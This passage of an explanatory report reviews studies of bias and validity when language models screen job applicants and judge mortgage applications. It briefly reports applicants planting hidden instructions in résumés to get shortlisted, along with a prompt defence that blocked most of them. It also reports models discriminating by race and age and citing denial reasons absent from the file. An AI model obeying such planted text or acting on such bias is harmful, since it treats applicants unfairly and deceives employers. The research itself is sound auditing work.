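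Older models favoured the first candidate much more strongly when they had to pick one of two. In Rozado's comparison of paired CVs, 21 of 22 models preferred whichever CV came first. The first CV won 63.5% of the time, a lead of 27 percentage points, which was about twice the gap in favour of women. Longer lists may strengthen this bias. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which did not involve hiring, models' choices shifted further towards the start of the list as the number of options grew.

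Order effects cancel out if each group appears equally often in each place, as in these two hiring studies. Otherwise they can look like discrimination. Suppose an auditor of Rozado's models listed the woman first in 60% of pairs. Women would then be chosen 0.6 × 63.5% + 0.4 × 36.5%, or about 52.7%, of the time, even if sex had no effect on the models' choices. An employer whose software lists applicants alphabetically or by date has the same problem with real people. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce the bias by submitting the same candidates several times in random order. This requires no change to the model, but every extra run costs money.

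The largest apparent racial penalty in Vohra and Ravikiran's study came from a mistake in how they assigned names to résumés. In the part of the hiring audit with reworded instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations below White ones, but the researchers had put the Black names on weaker résumés. Under the original wording, those résumés averaged 2.96 points, and the ones given White names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same résumés, the effect of rewording shrank to 0.01 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

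Comparing many groups at once can also mislead. Suppose a model scores one résumé under six names, and the auditor takes the difference between the highest and lowest scores. To measure noise, the auditor submits the résumé twice under one name and takes the difference between those two scores. Six random scores spread out more than two do, so the first difference will usually be bigger even if the model ignores names. If *R*<sub>k</sub> is the range of *k* scores and the noise follows a normal distribution, the ratio of the expected ranges is

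$$\frac{E[R_6]}{E[R_2]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft. They read a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias, but this effect accounted for nearly all of the apparent bias.

### Names signal class as well as race

Even a properly measured gap between names may reflect perceived social class as well as race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people in the United States. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. Stating the person's degree did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and White names, though an Ivy League degree made it much smaller.

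Auditors can't easily separate race from class by choosing higher-status names. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, but Gaddis (2017) found that people are less likely to perceive these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. A lower score for a candidate named Tanisha could therefore reflect race, class or both.

Models can associate a name with class without acting on it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with common and elite Chilean surnames. When the models guessed a person's background, seven linked the elite surnames more strongly with prestigious universities and schools. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 percentage points. But when the models scored applicants who were identical except for surname, the scores for the two groups differed by at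 most 0.1 standard deviations in five models, including Gemini. The other three showed no consistent preference for elite surnames. Class may therefore explain little of the gap between names in audits of models, although Chilean surnames are only a rough guide to how models treat American first names.

Audits that use different identity signals can reach different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, legal or salary advice. The prompts signalled whether the user was Black or White through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. On average, names made little or no difference to the advice, but dialect and labels often changed it. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the difference depended on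 the signal. An audit that finds no difference between Black and White names may therefore miss bias against an applicant whose essay or interview answers are in a Black dialect.

### Prompts that bring out bias

Audit results also depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found minimal bias with simple hiring prompts but more when they added realistic details about the company.

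*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a preprint from July, describes an attempt to provoke bias in three models by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit". It includes a positive control, a check that the models gave better candidates higher marks, because a model that ignored the résumés would also show no racial gap. But this control doesn't show whether the audit would detect a small racial gap. To test that, the auditor would have to plant one. Race and sex effects stayed very small throughout. The models did prefer candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the résumés were built. The one open model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

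Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found much larger effects from similar language. In six small open models, phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" in a job advertisement sharply lowered the scores of non-White candidates. But they stated each candidate's race outright, and a follow-up experiment identified that label as the main cause. Few real résumés state the applicant's race, so these results are a better guide to how small models react to racial labels than to how they would treat most applicants.

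### What a sound audit needs

An auditor should test the system that the employer will run, with the same model, prompt, settings and way of listing candidates. The applications should be real or realistic, and many should be near the cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran recommend using several formats, planting a known disparity, and checking that every group received the same applications in each part of the data.

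The auditor also has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, because that determines how many applications the audit needs. Suppose an employer wants to show that the gap is below 1 percentage point, and changing the name changes the decision in 6% of pairs, as in the invented example of 1,000 pairs earlier. If there is truly no gap, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test is about

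$$n = \frac{d\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{m^2} = \frac{0.06 \times 8.57}{0.01^2} \approx 5{,}100$$

where *d* is the share of pairs with different decisions and *m* is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number. The pairs should come from different applications, because running the same 12 files hundreds of times gives a precise answer about only those 12 files.

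## Do the scores pick qualified people, and does human review correct them?

A model that ignores names can still choose the wrong people. The better models of 2025 usually identified the stronger of two résumés when one clearly met more of the job's requirements, but hardly any evidence links models' scores to how people later perform at work. Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation before deciding.

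### Why validity is hard to measure

An employer can test a hiring score's validity by comparing applicants' scores with their job performance a year later, but only for the people it hired. If it interviews only applicants who scored 4 or 5, it never learns how those who scored 2 would have done. It could find out by interviewing a few randomly chosen low scorers, but that takes up recruiters' time, and none of the studies below did it.

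Researchers can instead check whether a model agrees with human recruiters, though recruiters can be wrong too. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine general-purpose models with Match Score, a product of their employer, Eightfold, on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They report that Match Score would rank a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose models and 50% for random guessing.

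This is a vendor's claim about its own product. "Successful" meant that the candidate got an interview, an offer or the job, so the test measured how well the scores predicted employers' decisions, not how well the people hired did their jobs. If some of those employers saw Match Score's ratings before deciding, that would have improved the test result.

### Picking the better of two résumés

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided the problem of missing outcomes by creating résumés so that they knew which candidate was better qualified. They collected 186 job advertisements and had a language model write résumés with exactly the required qualifications. They made stronger versions by adding one to three of the preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing one to three of the required ones. They then asked nine models to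 pick the better candidate or declare a tie.

The table gives results for six of the models. It shows ranges because two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the résumés. The last column is a rough calculation from the published error rates.

| Model | Picked the better résumé, one qualification apart | Picked the better résumé, three apart | Picked the worse résumé, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
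| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | Under 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Most of the models' errors were ties, which do much less harm than picking the worse candidate if a person then reviews the tied files. Llama 3.3 70B picked the better résumé less than half the time when the two were close, but it rarely picked the worse one. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B looks better in the first column, but it picked the worse candidate in nearly a fifth of all pairs. An employer that looked only at the share of correct picks might choose the wrong model.

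The models did worse on real, anonymised résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit. The share of correct picks fell by an average of 9 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4 dropping from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%.

Castleman and colleagues also tested whether models ignored irrelevant details. They gave the models two differently worded versions of one résumé, with different signals of race and sex, so the right answer was a tie. Most models rated the pair a tie less than 90% of the time. Some models' explanations cited "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted alike. When awards or memberships stated the candidates' race or sex, models wrongly preferred White men 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. This fits the pattern in recent bias audits.

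Even a perfect result on this test would prove fairly little, because one candidate in each unequal pair had all the other's qualifications and more. Recruiters usually have to weigh one strength against another, such as longer experience against a better degree. The test also depends on the advertisement listing the right qualifications. A model that passes can match a résumé to an advertisement, but it may still pick people who don't do the job well.

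### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

How an employer asks the question affects whether a model detects a missing qualification. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models on 210 résumés created for 14 jobs in India. The models judged them in six formats, including a pass-or-fail verdict, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice between two candidates. Fifteen experts checked the intended order of the résumés, with an average agreement of 81%, so the "right" answers were somewhat debatable.

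Scores reflected changes in qualifications better than verdicts did. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still passed the candidate every time. Asking about each qualification separately didn't reliably solve the problem. The models were good at detecting added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing required ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

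The same score could also go with different verdicts from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's scores to its own verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A candidate with a 60 would typically pass with the first and fail with the second. An employer that switches models but keeps its old cut-off could unintentionally change who gets an interview.

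Direct comparisons were the least reliable. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two picked it less than half the time when it came first. By contrast, most of the models in Rozado's hiring audit favoured the candidate listed first, so an employer can't correct for order without testing its own system.

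### Substance, keywords and hidden instructions

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested whether free versions of eight AI platforms could tell a suitable career from an unsuitable one. For a human resources job, ChatGPT's fast version scored an HR manager's résumé 83, a bank call-centre manager's 61 and a finance manager's 24. Grok's fast version scored them 92, 92 and 89.

In a second test, Webster submitted two résumés from waiters and baristas for a finance director job. One was well written and honest. The other was full of financial jargon in absurd contexts, such as overhearing customers discuss working capital. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés very low scores. The keywords accounted for 99% of the variation in scores from Grok's fast version and 98% from the slow version of Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot.

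Those percentages may overstate the effect. They don't measure how many points the jargon added, and Grok scored the same résumé almost identically each time, so even a small increase would account for nearly all the variation. The study also used only a handful of résumés, and it tested model versions from mid-2025. But Webster is right that a model giving everyone about 90 will pass a bias audit because it isn't evaluating anyone, which is the main argument.

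Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in a résumé, such as an order to shortlist them. Roy and colleagues tested prompts that clearly separated the résumé from the employer's rules and stated who could change those rules. These prompts cut the success rate of hidden instructions from about 96% to below 6%, though they worked better for some models than for others.

### Models prefer résumés that models wrote

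An applicant can gain an advantage without trickery by having a model write part of the résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models rewrite only the summaries at the top of 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They then asked each model to pick the stronger of two summaries, its own and the human-written one.

After adjusting for measures of writing quality, the researchers found a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points in the five larger models. This is the difference between a model's probability of picking its own summary and its probability of picking the human one. GPT-4o's result was 82 points, so it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Human raters sometimes thought the human summary was better, but the three models compared with the raters still consistently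 chose their own.

The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with five candidates who had human-written summaries and five who had model-written ones competing for four interviews. Candidates whose summaries came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. It would probably be smaller in practice, because the models saw only the summaries, while a real screener would also see the candidate's experience.

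Much of this "self-preference" may be a preference for the way models write in general. The effect was much weaker when models chose between their own summary and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% to 15.5% after the same adjustment, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. If the preference is general, applicants don't need to guess which model an employer uses, and those who write their own résumés lose out.

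Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better, reducing GPT-4o's bias to 30%. However, replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also have halved the bias, because the coins would outvote the main model a quarter of the time, whatever the quality of the candidates. An employer should check that such a panel still recognises good applicants before using it.

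### When many employers make the same mistake

A qualified applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another. That may not help if both employers use similar models.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model in the same way, their errors are identical and the chance is 20%, or one in five. Each employer is as accurate as before, and the average applicant still gets two rejections out of ten, but the rejections now all fall on the same people. Even partial overlap makes a large difference. If all ten share a single decision a quarter of the time and otherwise decide independently, the chance is

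$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 0.05$$

or one in twenty.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Employers therefore can't assume that models from different suppliers will make different mistakes.

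In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from ten developers choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, both before and after post-training. All ten models rejected the same applicant 5.6% of the time before post-training and 17.3% of the time afterwards.

Some of that agreement is desirable, because post-training also made the models better at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job. But it also made them 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. The share of applicants rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, with age accounting for most of the difference. Bone and colleagues could examine separate stages of post-training in only one family of models.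 In that family, the age bias came from training on example answers, the stage that also most improved the choice of candidates. Developers may therefore find it hard to remove the bias without losing some of the improvement.

The evidence from real applicants concerns an older kind of software. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score people on how they play online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. The researchers estimated that applicants would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten applications would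 be enough.

They also analysed the field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which large US employers appeared to decide independently of each other. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the applicants in the experiment were invented and had similar qualifications, while real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a different objection, that what matters is who ultimately gets a job rather than how many applications a screener rejects. Ten employers with one vacancy each will hire ten people whether or not they share a model, so sharing one need not leave more people unemployed. But it can repeatedly leave the same people unemployed for a reason unrelated to their ability.

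### Do people overrule a biased recommendation?

Employers often respond to these problems by having a person make the final decision, and the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review helps only if the person notices when the model is wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) were about equally qualified, and a fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves, with varying degrees of racial bias.

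Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner or systems analyst.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
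| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them almost exactly. When the bias was extreme, about 90% still followed the recommendations, whichever group the system favoured. For low-paid jobs, the figure was about 85%. Doubting the system didn't reliably stop participants from following it. Even those who called the recommendations poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only candidates from the other group.

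The experiment doesn't show that people would follow a model against their better judgement. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants didn't have to choose a worse candidate to follow the recommendation, and those who saw only one round could hardly have known that it was biased. The participants also weren't professional recruiters. In 15% of the original rounds they chose the unsuitable candidate, whom the system never recommended, so some were probably not reading carefully. Still, a tired recruiter with hundreds of similar applications might behave similarly.

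Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before seeing the résumés. Taking the test seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant.

### When the model interviews and a person decides

People may make better decisions when a model gives them information instead of a recommendation. Jabarian and Henkel (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025) ran a field experiment with a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The direct comparison of human and AI interviewers covers 53,660 applicants, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting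 Agents* (2026). A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants whom the AI had interviewed and 8.70% of those whom a person had interviewed, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. This suggests that recruiters had not simply become more lenient, since the extra hires should then have done worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

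The recruiters gave higher interview scores to people whom the AI had interviewed, but in their decisions they relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Jabarian and Henkel found that AI interviews covered more of the required topics, which might explain why recruiters had better information. Applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often after an AI interview (3.30% compared with 5.98%), though this measures what they perceived, not how recruiters treated them.

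This experiment provides some of the best evidence in the field because it follows real applicants into real jobs. But it covers only one company and one kind of work, and a month in a job is a short test. It also doesn't test a model's scores, because people judged the answers to the AI agent's questions. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

Employers can also lose good applicants by using AI interviews. In the Philippines, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. *Better Together* (2025) tested AI interviews of 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of invited applicants completed one.

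The recruiters in the Philippines reviewed AI-interviewed applicants before rejecting them. Many employers get too many applications to do this. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, so a person would usually see only those that the software recommended. Even a careful reviewer can't reverse the rejection of a good applicant whose file they never see. For human review to catch wrongful rejections, employers also have to give reviewers a random sample of the rejected files, preferably without the model's scores.

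## How do models treat loan applicants?

In most tests with mortgage applications, language models treated Black applicants worse than White applicants with the same finances. Recent hiring audits did not find this pattern. But most of the models in the lending tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the prompts often stated the applicant's race outright, which US lenders are not allowed to consider.

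### A mortgage experiment with race in the file

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. The public records include income, debts, loan amount and property value but no credit scores, so the researchers made versions of each application with scores of 640 (fair), 715 (good) and 790 (very good). They labelled the applicant Black in one copy of each version and White in another, which made six versions of every application, or 6,000 in all. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to recommend approval or denial for each one and to choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

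The model's approval rate was 8.5 percentage points lower for the Black versions than for the White ones, and the interest rates it set were 0.35 points higher. The gaps were largest for applicants with weak credit, reaching 13.3 points in approvals and 0.47 points in interest rates at a credit score of 654. That rate difference would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest on a typical 30-year loan. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that applicants' risk explains most of the racial difference in real lenders' denials. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which probably reflects risks that the researchers couldn't observe.

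Bowen and colleagues calculate that the label "Black" hurt an applicant's chance of approval by GPT-4 Turbo as much as a 120-point drop in credit score. That figure is so large partly because credit scores had little effect on the model's approvals. A 61-point increase raised the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a slightly larger racial gap, 9.8 percentage points in favour of White applicants. But credit scores affected its decisions about three times as strongly, so its gap was equivalent to about 47 points of credit score. The average equivalent across the models was 52 points.

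All eight models in the study charged Black applicants higher interest rates, by 0.07 to 0.47 percentage points. The racial gap in approval rates varied much more between models. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while GPT-4 approved 87% of each. Two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap. Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer when the applicant was Black. In up to ten attempts per application, it gave a usable answer for 74% of Black applicants and nearly all White applicants. If a lender sent the unanswered applications to a slower manual review, these refusals would put Black applicants at a disadvantage.

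GPT-4 Turbo also treated Hispanic applicants worse than White ones, though the approval gap was only about 2 percentage points. It set interest rates 0.17 percentage points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds. Its treatment of men and women did not differ significantly.

The effects were much smaller when the file didn't state the applicant's race. When distinctively Black or White names signalled race instead, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points and its interest rate gap to 0.10 points, both still in favour of White applicants. In another test, the files named the city with the highest or lowest Black share of the population in each state. Interest rates were 0.06 points higher for the cities with more Black residents, but approvals didn't differ significantly.

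These smaller effects are the better guide to what happens in practice, because a lender's prompt is far more likely to contain a name or an address than a racial label. Newer models may not penalise Black names at all. In the lending part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, five newer models rated files with Black names very slightly higher, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

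### Did the higher rates reflect real risk?

Bowen and colleagues also examined 1,000 loans for which they knew the borrowers' true credit scores and who later fell behind on payments. When the prompt left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates predicted late payments better than the rates lenders had charged. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit scores, so the model seems to have added little information beyond the score.

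When the prompt included race, the model charged Black borrowers 0.43 percentage points more than others with similar credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the property's value). Real lenders showed no significant difference between these groups. Black borrowers didn't fall behind on payments significantly more often, which suggests that higher risk didn't justify the model's surcharge.

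The evidence on late payments is weak, though. After adjusting for credit risk, the researchers estimated that Black borrowers were 2.5 percentage points less likely to fall behind, with a standard error of 4.3 points, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. Lenders had also approved all of these borrowers, so the comparison provides no evidence about applicants whom lenders refused.

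### Higher interest rates but more approvals

The direction of bias can depend on what the model is asked. For *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2024) wrote a prompt that described a loan applicant only as a Black or White man with a given credit score. At scores below 600, a small model from Mistral set higher interest rates for the Black man, but it was also more confident that the bank should approve his loan. Both differences shrank as scores rose above about 650.

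Cook and Kazinnik then generated 197 realistic mortgage profiles and had five open models set an interest rate for each. One version replaced the racial label with the applicant's college, which was either Howard University, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. The table shows how many percentage points more the Black applicant or Howard graduate would pay. A minus sign means they would pay less.

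| Model | Race and credit score only | Race and full finances | College and full finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Command R | −0.97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Command R+ | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Command R gave Black applicants interest rates that averaged almost a full percentage point lower when it had only their credit score, but 0.23 points higher when it had their full finances. A lender therefore can't assume that results from a short test prompt will hold for the prompt it actually uses. With the full finances, all five models charged Black applicants more on average. The race label changed the rate for only 17% to 42% of the profiles, so the average understates the difference for the applicants who were affected.

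The college test is less clear evidence of racial bias because the two colleges also signal different religions. Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

The race of the imaginary loan officer also made a difference. When the prompt gave only race and credit score, Mistral's model charged Black applicants 0.31 points more in the role of a White loan officer and 0.37 points less in the role of a Black one. With full finances, it charged them 0.14 points more in the White role and 0.07 points more in the Black role. A lender that gives the model such a role would have to test that part of the prompt too, even if it seems harmless.

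### The same finances in a different neighbourhood

A lender that removes names and racial labels still knows where the property is. To test whether the neighbourhood can act as a proxy for race, Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real mortgage applications from 2023 in California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. All came from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers made a second version of each by substituting a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's own income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. Four open models judged both versions under four different prompts, for a total of

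$$8{,}373 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 = 267{,}936$$

decisions.

Without an anti-bias prompt, three of the four models denied applications with a minority neighbourhood clearly more often than the same applications with a White one. The average gap in denial rates was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for Llama-Open-Finance-8B (a version of the same model adapted for finance) and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B had an average gap of only 0.6 points. The largest single gap was 20.6 points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with a Hispanic neighbourhood and about 34% of the same applications with a White one.

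These figures probably overstate what would happen with a normal loan file. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents, so the models didn't have to infer it from an address. That is closer to a racial label than to the city names that Bowen and colleagues used, which had no significant effect on GPT-4 Turbo's approvals. The prompt also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, because the public records don't include them. A model with so little financial information may give more weight to the neighbourhood.

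Real lenders had refused all of these applications, so the results may not hold for stronger borrowers. A large lender would also probably use a bigger model than those tested, which have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The paired neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income, though that is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

Even so, a lender could easily create this problem by adding census data to its prompts. Given the figures, it has good reason to leave out the neighbourhood's racial makeup.

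### Different reasons for the same refusal

US lenders must tell applicants why they were turned down, so applicants can also be treated unequally in the reasons they receive. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons a model chose from the standard list of nine when it denied both versions of an application.

The models usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood versions. Even Mistral-7B did this, though it had almost no gap in its decisions, so an audit of approvals and denials alone would have missed the difference. In New York, Mistral-7B gave an average of 3.47 reasons for applications with a Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.56 for the same applications with a White one.

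The models also differed in which reasons they added. The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Reason | Model | Neighbourhoods | Cited for minority version | Cited for White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Credit history | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Asian, California | 29.6% | 19.4% |
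| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Other | Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

Some of these reasons had no basis in the file. The prompt didn't include credit history, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited it for about half of the denied applications in Georgia's Black neighbourhoods and nearly as often in White ones. An applicant of any race could waste months repairing a credit record that was never given to the model. The difference in collateral is also hard to justify, because both versions had the same loan-to-value ratio.

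"Other" is the least useful reason because it gives the applicant nothing to fix or dispute. The jump from 7.7% to 51.3% comes from only about 78 pairs, but Mistral-7B cited "other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and racial group.

The researchers also compared the models' reasons with those of the lenders who had refused the applications. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If *L* is the lender's list and *M* the model's,

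$$J(L, M) = \frac{|L \cap M|}{|L \cup M|}$$

If the lender cited only the debt-to-income ratio, and the model cited that ratio, collateral and credit history, the similarity would be 1/3. The averages in the study ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, so the models often gave different reasons from the lenders. For three of the models, the match was slightly worse for the minority-neighbourhood versions, even though those were the applications the lenders had seen. The extra reasons therefore don't seem to come from imitating lenders. In an earlier analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, lenders gave collateral as a reason less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, whereas the models in this study cited it more often for minority neighbourhoods. Lenders did cite "other" more often for applicants of colour, as the models did for minority neighbourhoods.

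### What the anti-bias prompts changed

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with three anti-bias prompts. One told the model to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Another told it to judge only the applicant's finances and ignore the neighbourhood. The third gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner and warned that letting the neighbourhood influence a decision would be illegal. The table shows the average gap in denials in favour of White neighbourhoods, in percentage points. The last column shows in how many of the 60 combinations of model, state and group "other" was significantly more common for minority neighbourhoods.

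| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | "Other" more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anti-bias prompt | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Follow the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 29 |

The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood worked best. It more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, though it slightly increased Qwen2.5-7B's. The other two anti-bias prompts made models give the vague reason "other" more unequally, but with this one the count fell from 20 to 15, contrary to Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that anti-bias prompts increase this inequality.

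However, the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood had the side effect of making Llama-3.1-8B cite credit history significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of the 15 combinations. Without the instruction, it had cited credit history about equally for both kinds of neighbourhood.

The prompt about the law changed Qwen2.5-7B's explanations most. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, the model now gave fewer reasons than for the White versions (4.39 compared with 5.21), but it had replaced specific reasons with "other", which the applicant couldn't act on. It cited "other" in 68.1% of those denials, compared with 41.7% for the White versions.

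Bowen and colleagues got a much better result from a simpler instruction. Putting "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. GPT-4 Turbo is a stronger model, which may explain part of the contrast. The chat format may explain some of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues used the same format for all their models, and it wasn't the one in which Llama, Mistral and Qwen had learned to follow instructions, which may have weakened the effect of the anti-bias prompts.

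### How a conventional credit score can be biased

A conventional credit score estimates default risk, which a lender can check against repayment, whereas a language model's approval includes no such estimate. The score is calibrated if borrowers at every level of estimated risk default as often as estimated. If it is calibrated within each group, Black and White borrowers with the same score have the same risk of default, as do women and men.

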